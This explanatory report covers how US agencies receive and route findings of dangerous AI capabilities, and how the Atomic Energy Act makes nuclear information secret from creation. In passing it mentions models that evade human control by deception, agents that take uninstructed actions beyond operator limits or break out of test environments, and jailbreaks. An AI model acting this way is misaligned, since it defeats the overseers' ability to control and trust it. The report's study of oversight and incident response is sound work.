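# Which government agency should receive findings of dangerous AI capabilities, and when nuclear-related AI output is legally secret

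## What a dangerous capability finding is and what a government can do with it

Companies that build large AI models test whether the models can help people do serious harm. A tester might ask a model to break into a copy of a utility's control software, or to coach a novice through work with a dangerous virus, and see how far it gets. Outside evaluators and government laboratories run similar tests, and occasionally a customer discovers a worrying ability only after release. Someone in government usually needs to know about these findings, because the company can't repair the utility's software itself, may be unable to tell whether the weapons advice is correct, and has no good way of finding out whether a foreign state has a model that can do the same. In the United States, several agencies could receive the findings. The arrangements between these agencies rest mostly on presidential orders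 and voluntary agreements, and the White House has rewritten them more than once since 2023.

A capability finding is evidence, from testing or use, that an AI model can do something that would materially help cause serious harm. A model that recites an undergraduate textbook gives little material help to anyone who has the textbook. Testers therefore try to measure *uplift*, meaning how much more people can do with the model than without it. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the main biological worry about general-purpose language models is that they could enable more people to make and release a weapon. Some specialised biological models might also raise the ceiling on what an attacker could do.

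Nobody has a precise threshold for "serious" either. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, took their working definition from an executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that automate powerful cyber attacks, and models that evade human control by deception. They interviewed 66 experts for the project, many of whom independently complained that definitions like this one were too vague. The vagueness has costs in both directions. A company afraid of liability will report everything and bury the recipient, while a company unsure whether the law protects its report may keep quiet. Measurement was still unsettled two years later: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven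 Uplift* (2026), from the US standards agency, was a first public draft in November 2026, with comments open until the following February. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

### How it differs from a software flaw

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in a particular program, and the program's owner can usually fix it. Security researchers have built a routine around this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the owner privately, the owner writes a fix, and the details become public once users have had time to install it. O'Brien and colleagues loosely modelled their proposal for AI findings on this routine.

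A model that is very good at finding exploitable bugs in hospital software isn't itself broken. The bugs are in the products of many other companies, most of which may never have heard of the model. The model's developer can train it to refuse requests to find such bugs, add a classifier (software that labels conversations as concerning or benign), or sell access only to vetted customers. None of these measures reliably removes the ability from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who steals the weights may be able to recover the ability. Other developers are also likely to build models with the same ability later and at lower cost, whatever the first developer does.

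As O'Brien and colleagues point out, the same ability to find unknown flaws can be used to attack infrastructure or to repair the flaws. A government that only tried to suppress this ability would lose a useful tool for the repairs.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI developers exchange safety information, classifies flaws separately from capabilities. Its categories appear in the slides of NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). "Vulnerabilities & weaknesses" include jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. "Capabilities of concern" include advanced cyber skills and help with weapons. A jailbreak resembles an ordinary flaw because the developer owns the model and can try to block the trick. Its seriousness depends on what the model can do once it no longer refuses.

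A capability finding is also different from an accident. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so compromises the limits its operator set. One of its ten practices is to notify the government. Such an incident may well produce a capability finding, since an agent that breaks out of its test environment has shown that it can, but there can also be a finding without an incident. A model that has harmed no one may still be able to do something the government would want to know about.

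The White House made a similar distinction in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It called for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. How capable the models themselves are at hacking is assessed in a separate, classified process.

### Five jobs for the recipient

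Whoever receives a finding may have to check that it is real, decide whether it is secret, tell the developer what to change, warn the people who must defend against the capability, and inform the officials who make policy.

Checking a finding is hard because models can write fluent, confident instructions that would fail in the lab, and only a person who knows the right answer can tell. Testers can also make the opposite mistake and judge a model harmless because they gave up too early. For nuclear tests, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for testing models without significant modification and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out abilities that don't show in the ordinary version. A careful recipient would also test comparable models from other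 companies, because fixing one model achieves little if several others can do the same thing.

One reason to keep a dangerous capability secret is to give defenders time to prepare. According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders can get ahead of a misuse risk only if hostile actors don't yet know that the capability exists, or know but can't access a model that has it. A public announcement immediately rules out the first condition. But defenders can't use the time that secrecy gives them if nobody tells them about the capability.

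Feedback to the developer has to be specific to be useful. An engineer can do almost nothing with "your model is worrying on nuclear topics", but can tell what to block from "the answer to this question was correct in these two respects". When the correct answer is secret, though, feedback that specific reveals part of the secret. Once a developer knows what the problem is, it can restrict who uses the model and for what, tighten security around the weights, or hold back the release.

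Who gets warned depends on the hazard. A warning about a cyber finding might go to software vendors, banks, hospitals and power companies. Recipients of a biological warning would include the firms that make DNA to order, which can screen for dangerous sequences. A nuclear finding concerns far fewer people outside government. Defenders may also need tools as well as a warning. Under the June 2026 order, CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

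Finally, policymakers can do things that no testing body can. O'Brien and colleagues list export controls, intelligence collection on foreign developers, private warnings to allies and new legislation among the options. They also quote Representative Ted Lieu, who said in 2024 that fear of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, and that lawmakers would need to know what threat or harm they were trying to stop. A well-checked finding is one of the best ways to give them that information.

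These options do not include refusing permission to release a model. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, so a US agency with an alarming finding has to rely mostly on persuasion.

### Who could receive one

Six US bodies, or groups of bodies, are the main candidates to receive findings of dangerous AI capabilities. Their roles in AI testing come largely from the 2024 memorandum, the June 2026 order and the remit that NIST publishes for its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI was formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and began as the US AI Safety Institute.

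| Body | Main expertise | Handling of secrets | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Testing AI models across hazards; industry's main point of contact | Leads *unclassified* evaluations | None; works by voluntary agreement |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, NNSA (Energy Department) | Nuclear weapons and non-proliferation | Classified and unclassified tests, including with nuclear secrets | No power to license models; nuclear secrecy law is a separate matter |
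| National Security Agency, NSA (Defense Department) | Breaking foreign codes; protecting national security systems | Classified testing | Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models"; cannot block a release |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (Homeland Security) | Defending civilian networks and infrastructure | Holds classified threat reports; much of its advice is public | None; its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies |
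| Health agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health | Disease and biomedical research | The health secretary can classify up to Secret; most research is open | None over AI models; can attach conditions to research grants |
| Rest of Homeland Security | Chemical and biological threat information | Advises on classified evaluations | None |

The right-hand column has only one substantial entry, which needs explaining. A developer can decline to give the NSA early access to a model, but it can't decline the assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the developer may never learn the result, because the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". A top official said the NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), who also reported on the agency's key part in the government's voluntary testing programme.

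The table also shows why one body rarely does all five jobs well. The people who can check a model's answer about weapons can do so because they work with secrets, which makes it harder for them to talk to a company's engineers, and harder still to talk to a hospital. CAISI can talk to every developer, but it needs the NNSA to tell it whether a bomb design would work. CISA knows whom to warn about a cyber threat but has no comparable role in testing models. The NSA's position is complicated because a model that finds software flaws can help it attack foreign systems as well as protect American ones.

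CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. An office that size can't keep a first-rate team for every hazard, so it would have to borrow experts even if it could hold every secret. When the story ran, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that politics would affect the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and funding.

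The agencies have tried borrowing from one another. CAISI's predecessor set up a joint testing taskforce in November 2024 with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health; more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In biology, the White House science office has since announced its own group to monitor AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

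### How information ordinarily becomes secret

Most US government secrets are secret because an official decided they should be. The rules come from an executive order, for many years Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Under that order, an official with "original classification authority" can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. The information must also fall under a listed subject, such as intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, or the weaknesses of infrastructure that matters to national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. "Damage" makes the information Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret.

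To see classified information, a person needs a favourable background check, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a reason to know. The duty to keep the information secret normally falls on people who have signed that agreement. The Espionage Act can also apply to some people who never held a clearance, but prosecutors have rarely used it against them.

Suppose a company's own tester, working without a government contract, finds that a model can chain several software bugs into a working attack. The test record belongs to the company, and an official can't classify it merely because it is alarming. The company sends a copy to an agency, whose staff repeat the test and assess how well the attack would work against real systems. Their written assessment is government information, so an official can classify it. The agency may then be unable to explain its conclusions to the tester unless the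 company employs someone with a clearance or the agency writes an unclassified version. The choice of recipient can therefore affect how much of a finding becomes secret and who can be told the agency's conclusions.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information can be secret from the moment it exists, no matter who created it and even if no official has decided to classify it.

### The routing question

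Routing means deciding which government body receives a finding first and who else is told. A developer could go straight to the specialist agency, whose experts can judge the finding soonest, provided the developer has correctly identified the hazard and knows whom to contact. It could instead go to a general AI institute, which accepts every kind of finding but may have to pass the report on before anyone can say whether it is true. Telling both at once saves a step, but it creates two copies of dangerous information and leaves some doubt about who should reply.

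Official thinking on the related subject of AI incidents is not much more developed. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its November summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. The choice between a specialist agency and a general institute depends on how quickly the institute can pass a report on, how much the specialist can say in reply, and what happens when a finding fits no agency's speciality.

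## How a central office receives findings and passes them to specialists

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security (NSM-25) that tried to set out where findings about every hazard should go. The memorandum made a general AI institute, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, now CAISI), the central office, while specialist agencies kept the classified work. President Trump rescinded it in June 2026, but it is still the fullest official plan for a central office, and CAISI continues to work partly along its lines.

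### The division of labour in the 2024 memorandum

The memorandum divided testing by hazard and by secrecy. AISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out harmful activity without a person directing each step. DOE was to handle both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear risks, mainly through the NNSA. The NSA's AI Security Center was to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyber attacks. For classified biological and chemical tests, the memorandum called for little more than a roadmap and a pilot project.

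Every agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send AISI the results within 30 days of finishing them. If any agency concluded that someone could use a model to significantly harm public safety, the government was to tell the developer and recommend changes mainly through AISI. At least once a year, AISI also had to give the president a summary of the findings it had made or received.

Suppose the NSA had finished a classified test on 1 March and found that a model could break into the control systems of water plants. It would have had until the end of the month to tell AISI, which would then have told the developer. The memorandum set no deadline for that second step, so a company planning a mid-March release could have released the model before it heard about the finding. The NSA could have reported the finding sooner. It also wasn't clearly barred from contacting the company directly,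 since AISI was only the "primary" point of contact. But nothing tied the timing of another agency's results to the model's release date.

Secrecy was a bigger problem than speed. The rules that protect classified information overrode the 30-day rule, so the most sensitive results might have reached AISI late or only in outline. AISI staff would then have had to explain a finding to a company's engineers, perhaps without having seen all of it themselves. If an engineer asked which part of the model's answer was dangerous, AISI would have had to ask the specialist what it was allowed to say.

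In exchange, the developer would have dealt with one government office instead of having to reconcile advice from several agencies that hadn't spoken to one another. That office would also have seen all the results together. If a model became much better at planning long tasks, the cyber testers and the biologists might each see only a modest change, and only someone with both sets of results would be likely to notice the general improvement.

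The memorandum gave the NSA and DOE 120 days to develop their tests. It gave AISI 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release and 270 days to send the president its first summary. It is hard to know how well this would have worked, because the earliest deadline fell in February 2025, a month after the administration that set it had left office.

### What remains after June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the memorandum, along with its "associated guidance". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the old document had burdened the government's adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The rescission also ended the routing rules, though neither complaint has much to do with who should receive a capability finding.

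The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. Its 15 addressees do not include the Commerce Secretary, and it gives neither Commerce nor CAISI any task. It directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships are mainly meant to protect the companies' technology from theft and copying, but they may include joint red-teaming, which could easily produce a capability finding. The public text has no rule about where such a finding should go. The memorandum called for a classified annex, which may contain one.

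The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the change as a move from voluntary testing through a civilian standards body to "in-house" testing, with assurance written into contracts. This fairly describes the two documents' emphasis, but it compares two different jobs. The 2024 memorandum had already left agencies buying AI to judge whether a model was fit for national security use, and had expressly kept AISI out of that decision. The arrangement that ended in June 2026 was the one for models the public uses. Executive Order 14409, signed the same month, partly filled that gap by putting the NSA in charge of assessing cyber capabilities.

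CAISI's central role now has a weaker basis than before. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated in September 2026, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated it industry's primary point of contact and that it received 17 tasks under the president's 2025 AI Action Plan. Leading companies still voluntarily bring it their most capable models before release. It has a cyber team and a chemical and biological team, but no nuclear team. Neither of the existing teams was hiring.

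The Commerce Secretary can tell companies whom to call in the department, but can't order the NSA or the NNSA to hand over test results. The 30-day rule came from the president and applied to every agency. Without it, CAISI learns from other agencies only what they choose to share.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

Agencies show much of that goodwill through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which AISI set up in November 2024, less than four weeks after the memorandum, and has chaired since. According to NIST's announcement, the founding members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments included the NSA, the Pentagon's chief AI office, ten national laboratories and CISA. They were to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, covering nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity,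 critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

The taskforce can pass findings on as well as lend experts to CAISI. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) called CAISI a "central hub" for model testing across the government and listed distributing findings to partners in the national security community among the taskforce's goals. CAISI also has agreements with AI companies that give it privileged access to models before and after release, waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to jailbreak the models, and allow it to share results confidentially with the companies so that they can improve their safeguards.

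Findings have a working route from the developer to CAISI, on to the specialists and back again. But outsiders can't tell how many findings the taskforce has passed on, how long they took to arrive, or whether any agency acted differently as a result. The March slides listed the same members as when the taskforce was founded. Two months later NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies, though it may have been counting more loosely. NIST lists no published report among the taskforce's work. CAISI published assessments, such as one of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, under its own name, but has since stopped publishing them.

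The taskforce's legal basis has also changed. NIST presented it as a way to carry out the 2024 memorandum, which is no longer in force. The members can keep meeting, and NIST still lists coordination with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies as part of CAISI's role. But a member could now leave without going against a presidential instruction.

### A clearinghouse for reports from outside government

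The 2024 memorandum dealt mainly with tests that the government itself runs. A few months earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had considered what happens when somebody outside government finds something alarming and doesn't know whom to tell. They proposed a three-part system in which *finders* discover a capability, a *coordinator* receives and sorts the reports, and *defenders* act on them.

Findings could come from a developer's own staff, contracted evaluators, independent researchers or government testers. Congress would need to pass a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report, while everyone else could do so voluntarily. O'Brien and colleagues examined at length why people might not report. Companies worry that a government office will leak their trade secrets or that reporting will lead a regulator to act against them. Employees have often signed non-disclosure agreements.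 A researcher who can find no trusted channel may post the result online, which is about the worst outcome for defenders. The proposal therefore included legal protection for companies that report, modelled on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats, and a separate route for whistleblowers to reach officials who know something about AI.

The office would sort reports roughly as follows. Each report arrives on a standard form, with only as much detail as the coordinator needs, because a collection of dangerous findings would be an obvious target for spies. An electronic signature identifies reports from known developers and evaluators so that staff can review them first. Staff check that the finder chose the right category, since a cyber finding filed under biology would go to people who couldn't act on it. They then decide how urgent the report is.

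For that last step, O'Brien and colleagues wanted an equivalent of the scheme that CISA uses for software flaws. CISA's staff assess a flaw's technical impact, how easily an attacker could automate its use and how it might affect public well-being, then choose an instruction such as "track", "attend" or "act". This is more useful than a score out of ten because the recipient knows what to do. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that one official might use "high" for a capability with ten expected deaths, while another might keep it for a thousand. Agreeing on roughly how much harm each category covers would probably be harder than designing the form.

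The coordinator then sends the report to all members of the working group for that hazard at the same time. A specialist agency leads each group. O'Brien and colleagues suggested the NNSA for nuclear weapons, CISA for cyber threats, and either the Defense Department or the health department in their biological example. The group checks the finding, plans a response and brings in companies where needed. A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council. If no agency fits, the coordinator handles the problem itself until a more suitable lead is available.

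Central offices with similar functions already exist in other fields, including the National Counterterrorism Center and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to centralise only the receiving of reports and thought defence should stay with the agencies that know each hazard. A company with a good contact at the health department could still call that person directly instead of going through the coordinator. This considerably weakens the objection that a central office adds delay, at least for large developers that know the right people. The office would matter most to finders who lack such contacts.

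### One finding, followed through

In O'Brien and colleagues' cyber scenario, a leading company discovers partway through training that its new model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.

1. The company reports this to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, as leader of the cyber group.
3. CISA repeats the evaluation, is alarmed by the result and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile the company tightens security around the model and limits how it can be used.
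4. Federal agencies and the company use the model itself to search several infrastructure sectors for flaws, which the owners then patch. Policymakers require AI developers to guard against theft by foreign states.
5. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model and tries it on American infrastructure, with little effect.

This is a favorable scenario in which the finder is an honest company with every reason to cooperate, the hazard is obvious from the start, and nobody steals the model or builds a rival for a year. CISA can run the test because Congress has paid for agencies to learn how. In practice, the NSA became the government's tester of cyber capabilities, while CISA is still the agency that talks to hospitals and utilities, so the job that the scenario gives to one agency is split between two.

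The biological scenario is less straightforward and probably makes a better case for the coordinator. Academic researchers testing a biological design tool find that it gives real help in designing viruses once it has some extra training and supporting software. They tell the company. If the company doesn't pass the finding on, the researchers can report it to the coordinator through the whistleblower channel. Without a coordinator, they would have to work out which of half a dozen agencies to tell and whether doing so was legal.

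### Where to put the clearinghouse

O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious home for the office. They considered the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), AISI, CISA and a small emerging-technologies office in DOE. A shorter version of their paper for policymakers, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), recommended BIS, mainly because it was already receiving the safety test results that a 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to send the government. BIS also knew about AI chips from its work on export controls and had relationships with the companies that rent out computing power.

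They acknowledged that BIS had no instruction to coordinate anything, too few resources for the job and limited arrangements for sharing reports with other agencies. They added that a court might object to an open-ended reporting duty, because the order rested on a defence-production law that the government had previously used for limited surveys of industry. They also warned that the next administration might scrap the requirement.

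The 2023 order was revoked in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds similarities between some of its tasks and those in Executive Order 14409, but the newer order asks for a voluntary framework through which companies disclose their models. The main argument for BIS therefore no longer applies. The argument for AISI still applies to its successor, because companies may speak more freely to an office that doesn't regulate them.

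The clearinghouse would be cheap. Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that handling between 100 and 1,000 reports would cost $8 million in the first year, including $6 million for 15 staff. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which covers sorting and legal compliance but not the specialists' testing. CAISI's whole budget is $10 million, so it could perhaps afford to receive and pass on capability findings for the government or to be its general testing laboratory, but hardly both.

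Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed two fallbacks in case Congress did not act. The government could sign agreements with individual companies limiting how agencies could use a report, for example by ruling out its use in an antitrust case. Or an independent body such as MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, could act as the clearinghouse.

### The case for making CAISI the lead

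By late 2025 the debate had moved from who should receive findings to who should lead the government's work on AI risks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that the government make CAISI its centre of technical expertise on AI, designate it the lead among agencies on AI risks and fund it properly.

A handful of companies hold most of the expertise on advanced AI, but they lack knowledge of national security threats and have little commercial reason to manage them. The government understands those threats and is trying to catch up on AI. Companies share information voluntarily for now, but CNAS expected this to become less reliable as they had more to lose by being open. It wanted the White House science office to work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, for use if the voluntary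 approach failed. It also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers.

CNAS proposed that a working group, rather than CAISI, coordinate policy on AI and national security, led jointly by the science office and the National Security Council. CAISI would know what the models can do, and people closer to the president would get the agencies to act on it. That seems sensible, because a small office in a standards agency isn't going to win an argument with the Pentagon on its own. Even as the formal lead, CAISI could learn of a classified finding weeks after everyone else unless someone with authority over the NSA and the NNSA required those agencies to share it.

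By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing, according to ABC News. But ABC reported in the same story that one CAISI director was hired and fired within days in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. Companies share sensitive findings with people they have learned to trust, and CAISI's leaders haven't stayed long enough to build that trust.

### Britain, the European Union and California

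Britain's arrangement is the closest to the one CNAS wanted. Its AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models for a range of hazards, and relies on companies' cooperation for access. In February 2025, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would work more closely with the national security agencies. The partners included the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute was also to form a joint team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

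Britain's cyber link is simpler than the American one because the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises hospitals and businesses on defending themselves, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A British cyber finding can therefore reach both intelligence experts and those who advise the public on defence through one organisation, while an American finding has to go to both the NSA and CISA. In the joint team with the Home Office, experts on the model and experts on the crime work on the same finding from the start, instead of one group passing reports to the other.

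The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each such model, including its evaluation results, around the time of release. The office therefore routinely receives capability findings, even when nothing has gone wrong. But the Act leaves national security to the member states, and the Commission has no nuclear weapons laboratory or signals intelligence agency, so it would have to ask a national government for a classified opinion.

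NIST separates "incident reporting", a formal notice to a designated authority, from "information sharing", a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, includes elements of both. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A worrying test result on its own generally isn't an incident under this law. However, large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and these will probably include some capability findings.

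An emergency office is an odd choice to receive model evaluations. It can organise a response to a wildfire or an earthquake and pass incident reports to the federal government, but it has no particular means of checking whether a model's advice on weapons is correct. California has in effect set up a clearinghouse that can receive findings but lacks the specialists to assess them.

### Bills in Congress

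Only Congress could give a federal office lasting authority to demand findings, and current proposals would give that authority to different departments. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, and could not deploy a model until they had complied. Those who violated these requirements would be fined at least $1 million a day.

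DOE is a specialist agency in nuclear matters but closer to a general one in other fields, because its national laboratories also work on biology, chemistry and computing. It can test with classified information that CAISI's unclassified evaluations can't use. O'Brien and colleagues listed DOE's classified test facilities and its links to the NNSA as reasons to consider making it the coordinator. The risk is that DOE would apply its habits of secrecy to findings that software vendors and hospitals need to hear about quickly.

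The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has not become law. The main frontier-AI proposals of 2026 would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, and as of early December none of them had passed either.

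## How the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret from its creation

DOE's habits of secrecy come partly from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines a category of secret information called Restricted Data. DOE inherited this category from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and now administers it for the whole government. Under a doctrine known as "born secret" or "born classified", this information is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who worked it out.

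### The definition and the ways out of it

The definition, in section 2014(y) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, covers "all data" on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Read literally, the last of these includes much of the engineering of civilian power stations. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 2162.

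The Act never uses the phrase "born secret" or says that Restricted Data is classified. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist explains how the doctrine still follows from the text. Information that meets the definition of Restricted Data falls into that category without anyone having to act. The Act also has a procedure for declassifying Restricted Data, which implies that the data was already classified. The definition covers "all data", with no exception for data that the government doesn't own. On this view, officials cannot make information Restricted Data. They can only recognise that it already is, or declassify it.

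A report on bomb design stays secret indefinitely unless officials review and declassify it, whereas a report on troop movements is unclassified unless officials classify it. Many ordinary secrets also expire automatically after a set time, but Restricted Data never does (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, 2018).

Section 2162 of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lets DOE declassify data that it finds can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". When the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any dispute between the two departments.

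The other routes move information into a different secret category. DOE and the Defense Department can jointly transfer data on military use to Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. This lets soldiers see it with an ordinary military clearance. DOE and the director of national intelligence can similarly move information about other countries' nuclear programmes so that intelligence agencies can share it more easily. Since 2013 the same officials have been able to return some of this information, including information on weapon design, to the Restricted Data category.

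Publication is not on the list. If a newspaper prints a piece of Restricted Data, the information remains Restricted Data until DOE acts.

In 1981, Congress added a weaker control for unclassified material at the request of the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) contains rules against sharing this material without authorization.

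| Category | What it covers | How information enters it | Is it classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Weapons, special nuclear material and its use for energy | Automatically, by fitting the definition | Yes, until DOE declassifies it |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Mainly the military use of nuclear weapons | DOE and the Defense Department transfer it from Restricted Data | Yes |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Sensitive details such as security measures at weapons plants | DOE decides that it meets the legal test | No, but DOE limits who may see it |

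### Why Congress wrote it this way

In 1940, before their government asked them to, American physicists agreed among themselves to withhold papers on fission that might help Germany. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to Quist, German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, rejected it and never obtained enough heavy water to use instead. But early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped appearing in American journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

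Flyorov's story appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which also contains a history of the born-secret idea by Richard Hewlett, then DOE's chief historian. According to Hewlett, the first draft of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act was far more open than the law Congress passed. Senator Brien McMahon introduced it in December 1945 with a section headed "Dissemination of Information". That section would have left basic science unrestricted and let the new AEC restrict only "related technical information", within the limits of the Espionage Act.

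The senators changed their minds partly because news broke early in 1946 that Soviet spies had targeted atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and partly because the committee found the line between basic science and technique unworkable. The committee dropped that distinction. By April the section was titled "Control of Information", and a single category, Restricted Data, covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and generating power from it. The wartime bomb project had already kept all of this secret, so the new category roughly matched existing practice. President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

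The 1954 Act kept this structure but added the word "design" to the part of the definition about weapons and changed the test for release. The AEC could previously declassify data only if the data could be published without "adversely affecting the common defense and security", which was hard to show for almost anything nuclear. The new test was whether publication would pose an "undue risk", which let the AEC weigh the danger against the benefits. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and they needed information to do so.

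The AEC made the broad definition tolerable by declassifying whole subjects. In 1948, for example, it released mathematics, instruments and all physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. The AEC's general manager told Congress in 1956 that later discoveries in a released subject were not born classified. But Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office could be certain what it had released.

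In 1956 an expert panel advised Congress to limit the born-classified rule to nuclear weapons. The AEC objected that this would take power away from a civilian agency. It argued that if reactor information became secret only under the ordinary executive-order system, the Defense Department could decide for itself which of its reactor work to classify. Congress did not change the definition.

### Does "all data" include private data?

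Companies working for the AEC agreed to its secrecy rules by contract, but the AEC could rely only on the Act's text to bind anyone without a contract.

The AEC had asked the Attorney General about this, and in July 1947 Tom Clark replied that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic work, whoever sponsored it. He admitted that there were difficulties in applying the law to private activity, and suggested that Congress remove any doubt by adding a phrase such as "whatever the source or origin". The AEC sent the letter to the responsible congressional committee, which did nothing.

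In 1960 companies became interested in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium and might one day do so in small plants that were easy to hide. The AEC's staff eventually drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would have required a permit to pass on privately developed Restricted Data. In the draft, the agency took the position that the definition of Restricted Data included information from people who had never taken part in government atomic work.

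In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that the Act let the AEC control private information. He wrote that such control would have been a drastic step, and that one would expect Congress to mention it. He read the section instructing the AEC to control Restricted Data as a statement of policy that granted no power, and other sections as dealing only with contractors and licensees. The AEC's own expert, Franklin Parks, found "substantial merit" in these arguments but replied that the Act had to be read in light of Congress's determination in 1946 to protect the secret of the bomb. The Justice Department accepted the AEC's position the next year, on condition that the regulation dropped its references to criminal penalties.

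When the AEC published the draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee called the wording of the definition "fragile support" for such a large restriction on private people. It argued that Congress had never clearly faced the question, because important private research began only after 1954. That argument is probably a little too strong. Secretary of War Robert Patterson had warned the Senate committee in 1946 that the Espionage Act did not stop people from communicating military information that private persons had discovered, so at least some of the senators who wrote the definition had heard about the gap. But they did not say they were closing it, and Patterson's warning is weak evidence that Congress intended so large a power.

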